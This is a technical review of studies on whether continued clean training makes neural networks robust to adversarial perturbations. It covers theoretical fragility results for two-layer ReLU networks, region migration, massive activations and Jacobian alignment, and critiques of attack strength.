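Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) used Lyu and Li's theorem to prove a negative result in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. They considered two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow to separate two classes. Each training point has $d$ coordinates and norm $\sqrt d$, and any two points are nearly perpendicular.

They first proved that a robust network exists with one neuron for each training point. No change to a training point smaller than a fixed fraction of $\sqrt d$ can flip this network's answer. No classifier could improve on this by more than a constant factor, because the training points are at most $2\sqrt d$ apart.

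They then proved that every network satisfying the KKT conditions is fragile. If there are $m$ training points and each class has a fixed share of them, an attacker can flip the network's prediction on every point with a single vector of norm about $\sqrt{d/m}$, subtracting it from the points in one class and adding it to those in the other. The result holds for any width and any initial weights, provided that training continues until the network fits the data.

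The theorem allows at most about a third as many training points as coordinates, even if the points are exactly perpendicular. To see whether the result holds for more points, Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points with random labels, using 100 to 1,000 coordinates and up to $d^{1.5}$ points. A single change of size well below $\sqrt d$ still flipped the classification of every point whose margin was within 10% of the smallest, and these made up at least 92% of the training set. Networks with 100 to 8,000 neurons were about equally fragile. Vanishing gradients can't have affected this test, because it moved the points in a direction calculated from the training data, not from the network's gradients. A better direction could only have reduced the distance needed to flip the points.

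Robustness on new points matters more than robustness on training points, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to test data and to much larger training sets. The data form $k$ clusters, with nearly perpendicular centres of norm $\sqrt d$, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. If the training set is large enough to represent every cluster, any network that satisfies the KKT conditions classifies new points accurately, but a change of norm about $\sqrt{d/k}$ is enough to change the predicted class of nearly all of them. A different network can classify the same data and withstand changes of norm up to $\sqrt d/8$.

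Overfitting can't explain this fragility, because the networks generalize well. If the clusters are tight, even a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point resists changes of order $\sqrt d$. The contrast with the networks depends on having many clusters, since with few, $\sqrt{d/k}$ is not much smaller than $\sqrt d$.

In this setting, the harmful change depends only on the data, so it fools every network that training might converge to. Once a network has nearly converged, further training would not make a fixed adversarial set built with this change easier, unlike a set that an attacker fits to one checkpoint's weights.

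### Feature averaging

The robust networks in these proofs use a separate neuron for each training point or cluster. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved that gradient descent can instead turn every neuron for a class towards the average of that class's cluster centres.

An example shows why averaging makes a network fragile. Suppose there are 100 cluster centres, all perpendicular to one another and all of norm 100, with 50 in each class. Let $u_+$ be the average of the positive centres and $u_-$ the average of the negative ones. The network computes

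$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_+^\top x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u_-^\top x)$$

and answers "positive" if the result is above zero.

If the input is a positive centre, its product with itself is 10,000 and its product with every other centre is zero. The first term is therefore 10,000 / 50 = 200 and the second is 0, so the network classifies the input correctly by a wide margin.

The attacker subtracts 1% of each positive centre from the input and adds 1% of each negative centre. This shift consists of 100 perpendicular parts, each of length 1, so its norm is $\sqrt{100} = 10$. The first term falls from 200 to 100 and the second rises from 0 to 100. The two classes are now tied, so a slightly larger shift in the same direction changes the predicted class.

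The nearest centre of the other class is $100\sqrt2$, or about 141, away. A classifier that chose the nearest centre would change its answer only at the halfway point, about 71 away. The averaging network can be fooled at about a seventh of that distance, so it is more fragile than the arrangement of the centres requires. It still classifies every centre correctly, so a test of ordinary accuracy would miss the problem.

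### Why both results can hold

A network can have a large normalized margin and still be fragile, as the same 100 centres show. The table compares three two-layer ReLU networks. Each is scaled to give every centre a margin of 1, with the weights divided between the two layers to minimize their total norm.

| Network | Normalized margin | Shift that brings the margin to zero |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per class, aligned with the average | 3.5 | 10 |
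| One neuron per centre, no threshold | 0.5 | 14 |
| One neuron per centre, with a threshold | 0.005 | 50 |

The averaging network has the largest normalized margin because two neurons handle all 100 clusters. Giving each centre its own neuron requires larger weights in total and adds little robustness, because an attacker can still add a small amount of each of the 50 opposing centres to the input, and the responses of their neurons add up.

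The third network prevents this with a threshold. Each neuron outputs zero unless the input's component along the neuron's centre exceeds half the centre's length, so small amounts of many wrong centres have no effect. But each threshold requires a large negative bias, which counts towards the weight norm and so reduces the normalized margin. Vardi and colleagues give a similar example, comparing networks with and without thresholds on a dataset with one training point per coordinate.

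These figures also agree with the Lipschitz bound. The averaging network's normalized margin is about 700 times that of the network with thresholds. But with both sets of weights scaled to norm 1, its slope around a centre is about 3,500 times as steep, so it can withstand a shift only a fifth as large. Training that maximizes the normalized margin without limiting the slope can therefore reduce robustness.

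The theorems are also compatible. Lyu and Li proved that the normalized margin tends to rise during training, while the negative results limit the size of the shift needed to fool the final network. In the example, that shift could rise from 5 to 10 over a long run and remain far below 71. An experimenter who compared only early and late checkpoints would correctly report that robustness had doubled. The improvement on MNIST could be of this kind, although MNIST doesn't satisfy the assumptions of the negative theorems.

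### When the same process gives robustness

A different activation can make the larger normalized margin go with the more robust network. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced ReLU with an activation they call pReLU. For an input $x$ of norm 1 and a neuron with weights $w$, it computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x)\,\cos^{p-1}(x, w),$$

where $\cos(x, w)$ is the cosine of the angle between the two. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary ReLU. With $p = 3$, a neuron responds much less to inputs that point away from its own direction.

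Suppose the network has one pReLU neuron per centre, with $p = 3$, and the attacker applies the earlier shift of norm 10. The shifted input keeps 99% of its own centre and gains 1% of each of the 50 opposing centres. The neuron for its own centre therefore keeps about $0.99^3$, or 97%, of its response, while each opposing neuron produces only $0.01^3$, or one millionth, of a full response. Together the opposing neurons reach 0.005%, which is too little to change the network's answer. Min and Vidal proved that, if the clusters are tight, such a network withstands shifts of norm up to about 71 in this example, while an averaging network fails at about 10.

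Two-layer pReLU networks are homogeneous, so the normalized margin has the same meaning as before. In the example with $p = 3$, the margin is 0.5 for the network with one neuron per centre and 0.07 for the one that averages. With ReLU and no thresholds, the averaging network had the larger margin. Whether training toward a larger margin helps or harms robustness therefore depends on the architecture.

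Min and Vidal proved these levels of robustness for networks they constructed by hand. They conjectured that training with ReLU leads to the averaging network, and that training with $p$ of at least 3 leads to the network with separate centres. They supported this with a partial analysis and with experiments on data with ten clusters, in which the trained networks closely matched the constructed ones. Li and colleagues later proved the ReLU part of the conjecture in a slightly different setting, where the second layer's weights stay fixed.

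On MNIST, pReLU networks trained to tell odd from even digits were more robust than ReLU networks under Auto-PGD. Min and Vidal found that the pReLU networks' neurons had not learned individual digits, so the theory of separate centres can't be the full explanation. They think keeping more distinct patterns within each class may make the pReLU networks more robust.

More detailed labels can also prevent averaging. Li and colleagues proved that if the network is trained to predict the cluster and not just the class, gradient descent gives each cluster its own neurons. Combining the cluster predictions into two classes then produces a classifier that resists changes of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible order. Detailed labels alone don't guarantee this. Li and colleagues also constructed a fragile network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly, so robustness also depends on gradient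 descent reaching the robust solution instead of the fragile one.

They tested the idea by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. Under PGD attacks with $\ell_2$ budgets, a ResNet-18 trained on the ten original labels was more robust on the two-group task than one trained on the group labels. But finer labels leave much of the problem unsolved, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on ten classes and have almost no robustness.

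### When the neurons choose their directions

In these models, the neurons settle on fragile directions early in training. Min and Vidal describe two phases for networks that start with very small weights. The neurons first turn towards particular directions while remaining small, then grow while largely keeping those directions. With ReLU, these directions are the class averages. Extra epochs in the second phase make the neurons larger but do not separate the clusters they have combined.

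The theorem of Li and colleagues also covers a finite period of training, whereas the KKT results describe only the limit. The period begins after a number of iterations proportional to the inverse of the learning rate, and lasts for a time that grows roughly exponentially with the square root of the number of clusters. Throughout it, ordinary accuracy is nearly perfect and robust accuracy is close to zero for budgets of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. The theorem therefore rules out a late rise to the robustness of separate centres during this period, but not a smaller gain.

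This result depends on the strong assumptions that the initial weights are very small and that the number of coordinates grows at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters. Li and colleagues don't claim that these conditions are the weakest possible, and they observed averaging in a simulation with ten clusters and only 3,072 coordinates. They also observed it in the last two layers of a CIFAR-10 network trained to separate two groups of classes, but the rest of that network had already been trained on all ten classes.

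Practical image classifiers have many layers and larger initial weights, and their training data don't form perpendicular clusters. Lyu and Li's theorem covers deep networks but doesn't limit the growth of the Lipschitz constant. The negative theorems determine the distance to an error, but only for two-layer networks trained on special data. Humayun and colleagues explain delayed robustness by region migration, in which the bends in a deep network's function move away from the training images and towards the decision boundary. None of these theorems covers that process.

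## Do networks become robust long after learning the task?

*Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) found that clean-trained networks become somewhat harder to fool after they have fitted their training data. Humayun and colleagues later reported a much larger effect, in which adversarial accuracy rises late in training even at perturbation sizes that usually defeat any clean-trained network. Both groups generated new adversarial examples for each checkpoint, so examples made for an earlier checkpoint can't explain their results. Weak attacks could still explain them, especially the larger effect.

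### Training past zero error

Papyan and colleagues studied what they call the terminal phase of training, which begins when a network makes almost no errors on its training images. They trained three standard types of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on each of seven datasets ranging from MNIST to ImageNet. Each of the 21 networks went through 300 or 350 epochs of ordinary training with weight decay.

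During training, DeepFool was run on 100 test images per network, and the length of the adversarial change it found was divided by the length of the image. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, the average ratio rose by 0.0252 in the median case, so an attacker needed an extra change of about 2.5% of the image's length. The mean rise was 0.2452, almost ten times the median, so a few of the networks must account for most of the increase.

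DeepFool uses the logits, so rounding in the softmax can't have made it fail. But it often returns a larger change to the input than necessary, and if this excess grew during training, the measured gain in robustness would be too large. Papyan and colleagues also cut the learning rate tenfold twice in each run, so the extra epochs may not have caused the whole gain.

They linked the gain to neural collapse, a pattern that develops in the network's last hidden layer, which turns each image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. As training continues, the feature vectors of each class move closer to their average. The class averages become equally long and spread as far apart as possible, forming a simplex. With ten classes, the angle between any two averages is about 96 degrees. The final layer's weights line up with these averages, and the network comes to choose the class whose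 average is nearest to the image's feature vector.

Wide spacing between feature vectors protects against changes to those vectors, but an attacker changes the image. Suppose the averages of ten classes have length 1 and form a perfect simplex. Any two of them are then about 1.49 apart, so the boundary between them is about 0.75 from each. If the earlier layers can turn an image change of length 0.1 into a feature change of 0.75, that image change is enough to fool the network despite the wide spacing.

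*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) questions the link between neural collapse and robustness for a similar reason, because ordinary networks show neural collapse without being robust. In its experiments, small adversarial changes to images made the simplex disappear, and the images' feature vectors moved abruptly from one corner to another. Neural collapse therefore doesn't explain a gain in robustness, though the two may occur together.

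### A late rise at large budgets

Humayun and colleagues looked for an effect like grokking in networks that had already learned to classify test images. They trained a fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST images, small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They also trained a 12-layer GPT language model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works.

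They used the Adam optimizer and left out batch normalization, a common component that standardizes the inputs to each neuron. Only the MNIST networks had weight decay, at 0.01. After each weight update, they attacked the test data with PGD at $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0.03 to 0.20. The step size was 0.0156, and the attack took 100 steps on MNIST and 10 elsewhere. For the GPT, they perturbed the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers the network uses to represent characters.

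On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18's robust accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 updates. Humayun and colleagues report that it almost equalled ordinary test accuracy after 200,000 updates. The MNIST network's robust accuracy also began to rise after about 10,000 updates, although its ordinary accuracy had levelled off much earlier.

The same number of updates can mean very different amounts of training. The MNIST network processed 200 of its 1,000 images per update, so 10,000 updates took 2,000 epochs. Several batch sizes were tried for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With a batch size of 64, 10,000 updates take about 13 epochs and 200,000 take 256. Measured in epochs, the rise on CIFAR-10 began within the length of an ordinary training run.

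Robustness did not always improve steadily. When Humayun and colleagues multiplied an MNIST network's initial weights by eight to delay generalization, its robustness rose and fell repeatedly, so the measured robustness depended on which checkpoint was chosen.

### Local complexity and region migration

Humayun and colleagues attribute the late rise to a change in where the network's function bends. A ReLU neuron's output bends where its input crosses zero. Together, these bends divide the space of possible images into regions, and within each region the network computes a linear function plus a constant.

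Counting all the regions around an image would take far too long, so they estimate the density of bends with a measure called local complexity:

1. Choose 25 random directions at right angles to one another. Move a distance of 0.005 from the image both ways along each direction, which gives 50 points.
2. Feed the points into the first layer. Count every neuron whose input is positive for some of the points and negative for others, because its bend passes between them.
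3. Pass the points through to the next layer and count again.
4. Add up the counts from all the layers, then average the totals over about 1,000 images.

They checked the estimate against SplineCam, a program that finds the regions exactly, on 20 checkpoints of a small MNIST network. Both methods showed the same trend.

In most of the experiments, local complexity first fell, then rose until the network had fitted the training data, then fell again. The second fall always started before the delayed rise in accuracy or robustness. Local complexity also fell around random points, which suggested that the bends were gathering somewhere that neither set of points covered.

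Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam to draw the network's linear regions on a flat slice through three training images. Late in training, the bends between regions crowded around the decision boundary, a change called region migration. In one network, two areas near the boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two areas of the same size further away contained about 33,000 and 32,000. Region migration leaves each training image in a large region where the function is linear, while the output changes steeply near the boundary. Humayun and colleagues don't know why it happens so late.

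Growing logits alone can't produce this pattern. The bend of a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ lies at a distance of $|w^\top x + b| / \|w\|$ from its input $x$, and doubling both $w$ and $b$ leaves this distance unchanged. The fall in local complexity is therefore good evidence that the shape of the function changes.

But a small change to an image can easily make a network misclassify it even when the image is far from any bend. The linear classifier with four weights has no bends, so its local complexity is zero everywhere, yet small changes to its input make it give the wrong answer. A large linear region helps only if the function's slope inside it is small compared with the margin.

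Local complexity is also measured over a much smaller neighbourhood than the attack covers. On CIFAR-10, changing every colour value by 0.03 moves the image an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.66, over 300 times the 0.005 radius used to measure local complexity. Increasing the radius to match would make the count less reliable, because the layers badly distort neighbourhoods with a radius above about 0.014.

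### What hastens or prevents the rise

Humayun and colleagues varied the training conditions to see what changed the timing.

| Change | Data and network | Effect on the late rise |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | earlier |
| From 2 to 6 layers | MNIST, fully connected | earlier |
| From 6 to 12 layers | Shakespeare, GPT | earlier |
| Width from 20 to 2,000 neurons | MNIST, fully connected | earlier |
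| Width from 16 to 64 filters | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | earlier |
| From 1,000 to 60,000 training images | MNIST, fully connected | earlier |
| From 1,000 to 60,000 randomly labelled images | MNIST, fully connected | later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | MNIST, fully connected | later |
| Adding batch normalization | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and convolutional network | absent or much later |

The effect of weight decay is less clear than it appears in the table. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, region migration came earlier with some amounts of weight decay and later with others.

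The result for batch normalization matters most in practice because, as Humayun and colleagues note, nearly all high-performing networks use it. For each neuron, batch normalization subtracts the average weighted sum over a batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a neuron's weighted sums for four images are 1, 2, 3 and 6. Without batch normalization, training could set a bias that puts the bend at 10, beyond all four images. Batch normalization subtracts the average, 3, which puts the bend among them. This position also minimizes the mean squared distance from the bend to the images.

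Batch normalization then adds a learned shift, which could in principle move the bend away again, but in the experiments it didn't do so enough. When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalization to the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, local complexity stayed higher and robust accuracy no longer rose. In a ResNet-18 with batch normalization on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept increasing.

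Papyan and colleagues, however, found gains in networks with batch normalization, which they added to their VGG networks and which standard ResNets and DenseNets already include. The two results are compatible. Papyan and colleagues used DeepFool, which measures how far an input must be moved to change its classification. Humayun and colleagues tested only budgets of 0.03 and above, which would miss gains at smaller distances.

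### Was the PGD attack strong enough?

The clean-trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 reportedly loses almost no accuracy under attack. That would be extraordinary at the usual budget of 8/255, where even the most robust of the adversarially trained networks that Bunzel collected loses 18 percentage points.

The comparison depends on the pixel scale, which Humayun and colleagues don't state. Their step size of 0.0156 equals 4/256, which suggests that pixel values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, their smallest budget, 0.03, is close to 8/255. But many programmers subtract the mean from the pixel values and divide by the standard deviation, as Papyan and colleagues did. If the standard deviation is a quarter of the pixel range, a budget of 0.03 on the rescaled values is only about 2/255 on the 0-to-1 scale.

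On CIFAR-10, the attack's ten steps of 0.0156 can move a pixel value by at most 0.156. If the attack starts from the original image, it can't use the full budget of 0.16 or 0.20, so the two settings will give identical results. With a random start, some pixel values can reach the limit, but at a budget of 0.20, ten steps are enough from only 39% of starting positions. Humayun and colleagues don't say which start they used. The problem doesn't affect the budgets of 0.03 and 0.06, or the 100-step attack on MNIST.

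Too few steps would limit how far the attack can move an image and make robust accuracy too high, but that limit is the same at every checkpoint, so it can't by itself explain a rise. Large logits could explain one, because they can make the attack's gradients round to zero. If this happens on every image and the attack has no random start, the images don't change and robust accuracy exactly equals ordinary accuracy. The two are nearly equal on CIFAR-10, which is therefore a warning sign, especially if it holds at all six budgets, since true robust accuracy would normally be lower at 0.20 than at 0.03.

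The CIFAR-10 networks had no weight decay and probably used cross-entropy. Logits grow most easily under these conditions. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed the same set-up in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* and used cross-entropy for all their networks except those on MNIST.

Growing logits could also explain why batch normalization removed the effect. The convolutional network had five convolutional layers and two linear layers. If we ignore biases, increasing the weights in all seven layers by 10% nearly doubles the logits, because $1.1^7$ is about 1.95. With batch normalization after each convolution, scaling up the convolutional weights doesn't change the logits, so they grow by only 21% unless the learned scaling factors also grow. An attack on cross-entropy could then keep working for longer. The rescaling test, which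 divides the logits by a constant before the attack, could help distinguish this explanation from region migration.

The MNIST result is more convincing. Fahradyan and colleagues report that the MNIST set-up used a squared-error loss, which trains each output towards a fixed target and so does not push the logits to keep growing. The attack also had ten times as many steps. The result agrees with the smaller gain that Lyu and Li measured on MNIST with a minimum-distance attack, although their network and loss were different.

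Humayun and colleagues also report one AutoAttack test, in which robustness rose "during delayed generalization". They don't name the network, but this description suggests that its ordinary accuracy was still rising, as in their MNIST experiments with enlarged initial weights. Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so some of the increase may reflect higher ordinary accuracy. This test can't confirm the result for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, whose test accuracy had already levelled off.

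### AutoAttack at smaller budgets

Fahradyan and colleagues measured robustness throughout training with AutoAttack, partly to rule out gradient masking. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, Imagenette and Shakespeare's works, and also tested saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models trained on a large text collection called The Pile. They again left batch normalization out of the ResNet-18. In all these settings, accuracy under attack rose as local complexity fell.

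Their attack includes the DLR loss, which doesn't weaken when the logits grow, so rounding in the softmax can't be the only reason for the rise in their image classifiers. But their version of AutoAttack is much lighter than the standard one. Each of its three gradient-based parts takes 10 steps from 5 starting points, for a total of 150 steps per image across the three, compared with up to 1,900 in the standard version. Square Attack has 2,000 tries instead of 5,000. For the language models, they left out Square Attack, so there was no gradient-free check.

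The budgets are also much smaller on everything except MNIST.

| Data | Networks of Humayun and colleagues | Smallest budget | Networks of Fahradyan and colleagues | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected | 0.03 | fully connected, residual | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional, ResNet-18 | 0.03 | ResNet-18, ViT Tiny | 0.0025 |
| Imagenette | ResNet-18 | 0.03 | ViT Small | 0.0025 |
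| Shakespeare | GPT | 0.03 | GPT | 0.01 |
| The Pile | none | none | Pythia 160M | 0.001 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.0025 is less than one brightness level and a twelfth of the smallest budget that Humayun and colleagues list. The ResNet-18 result therefore supports a late gain in robustness to tiny changes, but it doesn't confirm robustness at 0.03. Budgets for language models can't be converted to brightness levels, because they apply to embeddings. Someone typing a prompt can't make small changes to embeddings, because they can only choose among existing tokens.

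### Massive activations

Fahradyan and colleagues attribute region migration to massive activations. These are values inside a network, typically fewer than ten, that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Researchers first noticed them in large language models, and Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in image classifiers, where the largest values reached about 15,000 in ResNet-18 and 2,000 in ViT Small.

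One large value can keep a neuron's input far from zero. Suppose a layer receives a vector with one entry of 1,000, while the other entries together have length 50. A neuron has a weight of 0.1 on the large entry, its other weights together have length 1, and its bias is zero. The large entry contributes 100, and the others can cancel at most 50 of that. The neuron's input is therefore at least 50, so its bend is at least about 50 away. If the large entry were 1, the other entries could cancel its contribution, and the bend could pass through the point.

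In networks with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, a massive activation that appears early can carry through to later layers. Fahradyan and colleagues proved that a large enough activation keeps every bend at least a chosen distance from the input. But the required size can grow exponentially with depth, because each layer may magnify a change to the image. If each layer can double the change, it can be 512 times as large by the time it reaches the tenth layer. The proof covers fully connected networks with residual connections, but not attention or normalization layers. It also concerns the distance to a bend, not the distance to an error.

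One experiment tested whether massive activations matter by setting the largest ones to zero in trained networks, then doing the same with randomly chosen activations. It measured consistency, the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they are correct.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | none | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
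| ViT Tiny | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| GPT | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| GPT | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| GPT | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Removing the largest activations reduced consistency and increased local complexity in all three networks, which fits the explanation. But it also badly damaged the networks, and the GPT lost more than half its accuracy. This damage may lower a network's confidence in its answers, which would make them easier to change. Removing random activations is a weak control because it did almost no damage. A better control would disrupt other activations until accuracy fell by the same amount, then compare consistency.

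The first row for each network also shows how limited its robustness is. Even with nothing removed, the attack changed 60% of ViT Tiny's predictions and 93% of Pythia 160M's. If these tests used the same budgets as the training curves, very small changes were enough to alter most predictions.

Massive activations can't easily explain every case of region migration either. Fahradyan and colleagues found that in an eight-layer network without residual connections, large activations appeared in the first layer but faded in later ones. Humayun and colleagues reported region migration in fully connected and convolutional networks that, by their description, were also plain stacks of layers.

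### An earlier rise in language models

Fahradyan and colleagues found that in Pythia 1.4B, a larger model from the same family, massive activations grew while local complexity fell and accuracy under attack rose. These changes came relatively early in training, whereas in the smaller experiments robustness began to rise long after ordinary accuracy had levelled off. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that Pythia's much larger training set made the changes happen earlier, because Humayun and colleagues had found that more training data had this effect on MNIST.

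The early timing weakens the evidence for delayed robustness. While a language model is still learning to predict the next token, its accuracy under attack can rise because it predicts more tokens correctly even without an attack. Measuring accuracy under attack only on tokens that every checkpoint predicts correctly without one would reduce this effect.

### Jacobian alignment

A network can also become more robust if its slopes point in a better direction. *GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) develops this explanation using the Jacobian, a table of slopes with one row for each logit and one column for each input value. A network is Jacobian-aligned at an image if every row is a multiple of that image.

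Their argument applies to the network's function within a single linear region, with no constant term. Suppose all the rows of the Jacobian are multiples of one vector $v$. The difference between any two logits is then a multiple of $v^\top x$, so the attacker has to bring $v^\top x$ to zero. The shortest change that does this has length

$$\frac{|v^\top x|}{\|v\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos(v, x)|.$$

This distance is greatest when $v$ points in the same direction as the image. For an image with two values, (3, 4), the vector $v = (4, -2)$ gives a distance of about 0.9, while $v = (3, 4)$ gives 5, the image's full length, so the attacker would have to erase the whole image. In a real network, the change would usually cross into another linear region, where the slopes may be different, long before the image was erased, so the formula doesn't guarantee such a large distance.

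Walker and colleagues proved that minimizing the loss leads to alignment if the Jacobian's size stays below a fixed limit and the constant terms are zero. Ordinary training doesn't impose such a limit, and weight decay does so only indirectly. Their method, GrokAlign, adds a penalty on the Jacobian's size to the loss. It needs no adversarial examples, but it isn't clean training in the strict sense because it changes the loss. Any gain it brings is therefore evidence for the penalty rather than for extra epochs of ordinary training.

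Walker and colleagues did see a late improvement in one experiment without the penalty. They trained a two-layer network with weight decay on data in which only the first two of 40,000 input values determined the label. The network first learned to classify new examples, then became less sensitive to the irrelevant inputs. However, they tested this with random noise, which is much easier to resist than a change an attacker has chosen.

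They trained a convolutional network on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images for 36,000 updates (9,000 epochs) with a squared-error loss, and measured robust accuracy using AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy improved with the Jacobian penalty. With weight decay alone, it declined as training continued, and the Jacobian stayed poorly aligned.

In this important counterexample, longer training on clean data made the network easier to fool. The team included all three researchers who first reported delayed robustness. The experiment wasn't a direct replication, because it used a much smaller training set and a different loss, weight decay and attack. The smaller training set may have delayed the effect, as a smaller set did on MNIST. But the run lasted more than three times as many updates as the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 had needed before its robust accuracy began to rise. Rounding is also unlikely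 to have weakened the attack, because the loss gave the logits fixed targets.

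## When does further clean training leave robustness flat or lower it?

The convolutional network that Walker and colleagues trained for 9,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 became easier to fool. In other studies of longer clean training, accuracy can rise under weak attacks but stay near zero under stronger ones. Robustness falls most clearly when clean training starts from a network that is already robust.

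### Self-supervised image models

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, attacked released versions of two image models, SwAV and MoCoV3, that had been trained for different numbers of epochs. Both models learn from unlabelled ImageNet photographs. SwAV groups the photographs into clusters, while MoCoV3 learns to give similar feature vectors to two altered views of the same photograph and dissimilar ones to different photographs. A linear classifier on top of the features then learns the thousand ImageNet classes from labelled images. Neither stage uses adversarial examples, but the first uses a different loss from ordinary classification.

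The evaluation used 34 attacks. Eighteen build a separate change for each image, and the other 16 build a universal perturbation, a single change added to every image. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, average accuracy under each group of attacks, and the results of 20-step PGD at two $\ell_\infty$ budgets.

| Model | Epochs | Unaltered | Per-image average | PGD, budget 0.25 | PGD, budget 1 | Universal average |
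|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 100 | 72.0% | 24.4% | 18.9% | 0.3% | 32.9% |
| SwAV | 200 | 73.8% | 25.7% | 21.3% | 0.2% | 36.5% |
| SwAV | 400 | 74.6% | 26.6% | 23.7% | 0.2% | 39.8% |
| SwAV | 800 | 75.3% | 27.9% | 26.5% | 0.2% | 37.8% |
| MoCoV3 | 100 | 68.9% | 30.7% | 37.9% | 0.5% | 41.4% |
| MoCoV3 | 300 | 72.8% | 33.0% | 42.0% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
| MoCoV3 | 1,000 | 74.6% | 34.1% | 42.4% | 1.1% | 47.8% |

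Çağatan and colleagues describe the improvement under per-image attacks as about 1%, but the averages in their tables rise by 3.5 percentage points for SwAV and 3.4 for MoCoV3. Much of this rise reflects better accuracy on unaltered images. As a share of that accuracy, the per-image average rose from 33.8% to 37.0% for SwAV and from 44.5% to 45.7% for MoCoV3.

The averages also mix attacks of very different strength. One attack changes a single pixel and lowers accuracy by only a few points, so accuracy under this attack rises whenever ordinary accuracy does. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeds on nearly every image at every checkpoint. It looks for the smallest change that works, so the size of that change would have been more informative than the success rate.

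The PGD budgets of 0.25 and 1 are almost certainly in brightness levels out of 255, since a budget of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image. With eight times as much training, SwAV's accuracy against changes of up to a quarter of a level rose by 7.5 points, more than twice the rise in its accuracy on clean images. Against changes of up to one level, its accuracy stayed near zero, so the extra training brought no useful robustness even at a quarter of the customary ImageNet budget.

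Small differences between these scores mean little. At a budget of 0.25, all seven checkpoints classified slightly more images correctly after 40 steps of PGD than after 20. At a budget of 1, the 100-epoch MoCoV3 scored 0.5% after 20 steps and 1.8% after 40. A longer attack should not do worse, so the step size or some other setting probably weakened it. Each version may also come from its own training run with its own learning-rate schedule, so the versions may differ in more than the number of epochs.

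### Were the attacks rebuilt for each checkpoint?

The per-image attacks use the gradients or scores of the network under test, so each new network normally gets new adversarial examples. The near-zero accuracy at a budget of one level is evidence that this happened here, because examples built against another checkpoint would probably have left many more images correctly classified. Outdated examples therefore probably don't explain SwAV's gain at the smaller budget.

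Çağatan and colleagues explain how each universal attack works, but they don't specify whether they reran it for each checkpoint. Some of these attacks compute their perturbation from many images, while others use no images and try to oversaturate the network's layers. All of them compute the perturbation against a particular network, so it can become less effective as that network trains. The results of one strong method suggest that they did rerun the attacks, because it left SwAV with between 1.9% and 3.6% accuracy at all four checkpoints, with no upward trend.

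Their summary describes SwAV's accuracy under universal attacks as rising from 33% to 40%, but the 40% comes from epoch 400, and by epoch 800 accuracy had fallen to 37.8%. Two closely related attacks on the network's early layers account for the fall. Accuracy under them dropped from 33.4% and 34.7% to 10.9%, while average accuracy under the other 14 attacks rose by about 1 point. With swings this large, the average depends heavily on which attacks the experimenter includes.

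MoCoV3's average rose from 41.4% to 47.8% without a late fall. But even a freshly built universal perturbation is a weak test of robustness, because the attacker must use the same change on every image. An attacker with the same budget who can change each image differently will do at least as well, so accuracy under universal attacks can rise by several points without any change in robust accuracy.

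### A bound that loosens with training

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* that longer training makes networks more vulnerable. They mainly studied graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. In their main datasets, Cora and CiteSeer, the items are academic papers and the links are citations. Each layer of the network combines a paper's features with those of linked papers. An attacker can change the features or add and delete links.

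They also give a version of their theory for ordinary networks, which is simpler. It has two steps. A change of size $\epsilon$ to the input can change the output of a network with $T$ layers by at most $\epsilon$ times the product of the norms of its weight matrices. This holds for activations such as ReLU, which never magnify a difference. The second step limits how fast those norms can grow. If the loss is smooth and the learning rate is small enough, each epoch of gradient descent can at most double a layer's norm and add the norm of $W_*$, the weights towards which training converges. Write $a_i$ for the norm of layer $i$'s initial weights and $b_i$ for the norm of its weights in $W_*$. After $t$ epochs, the output can therefore change by at most

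$$\gamma = \epsilon \prod_{i=1}^{T} 2^t\,(a_i + 2b_i).$$

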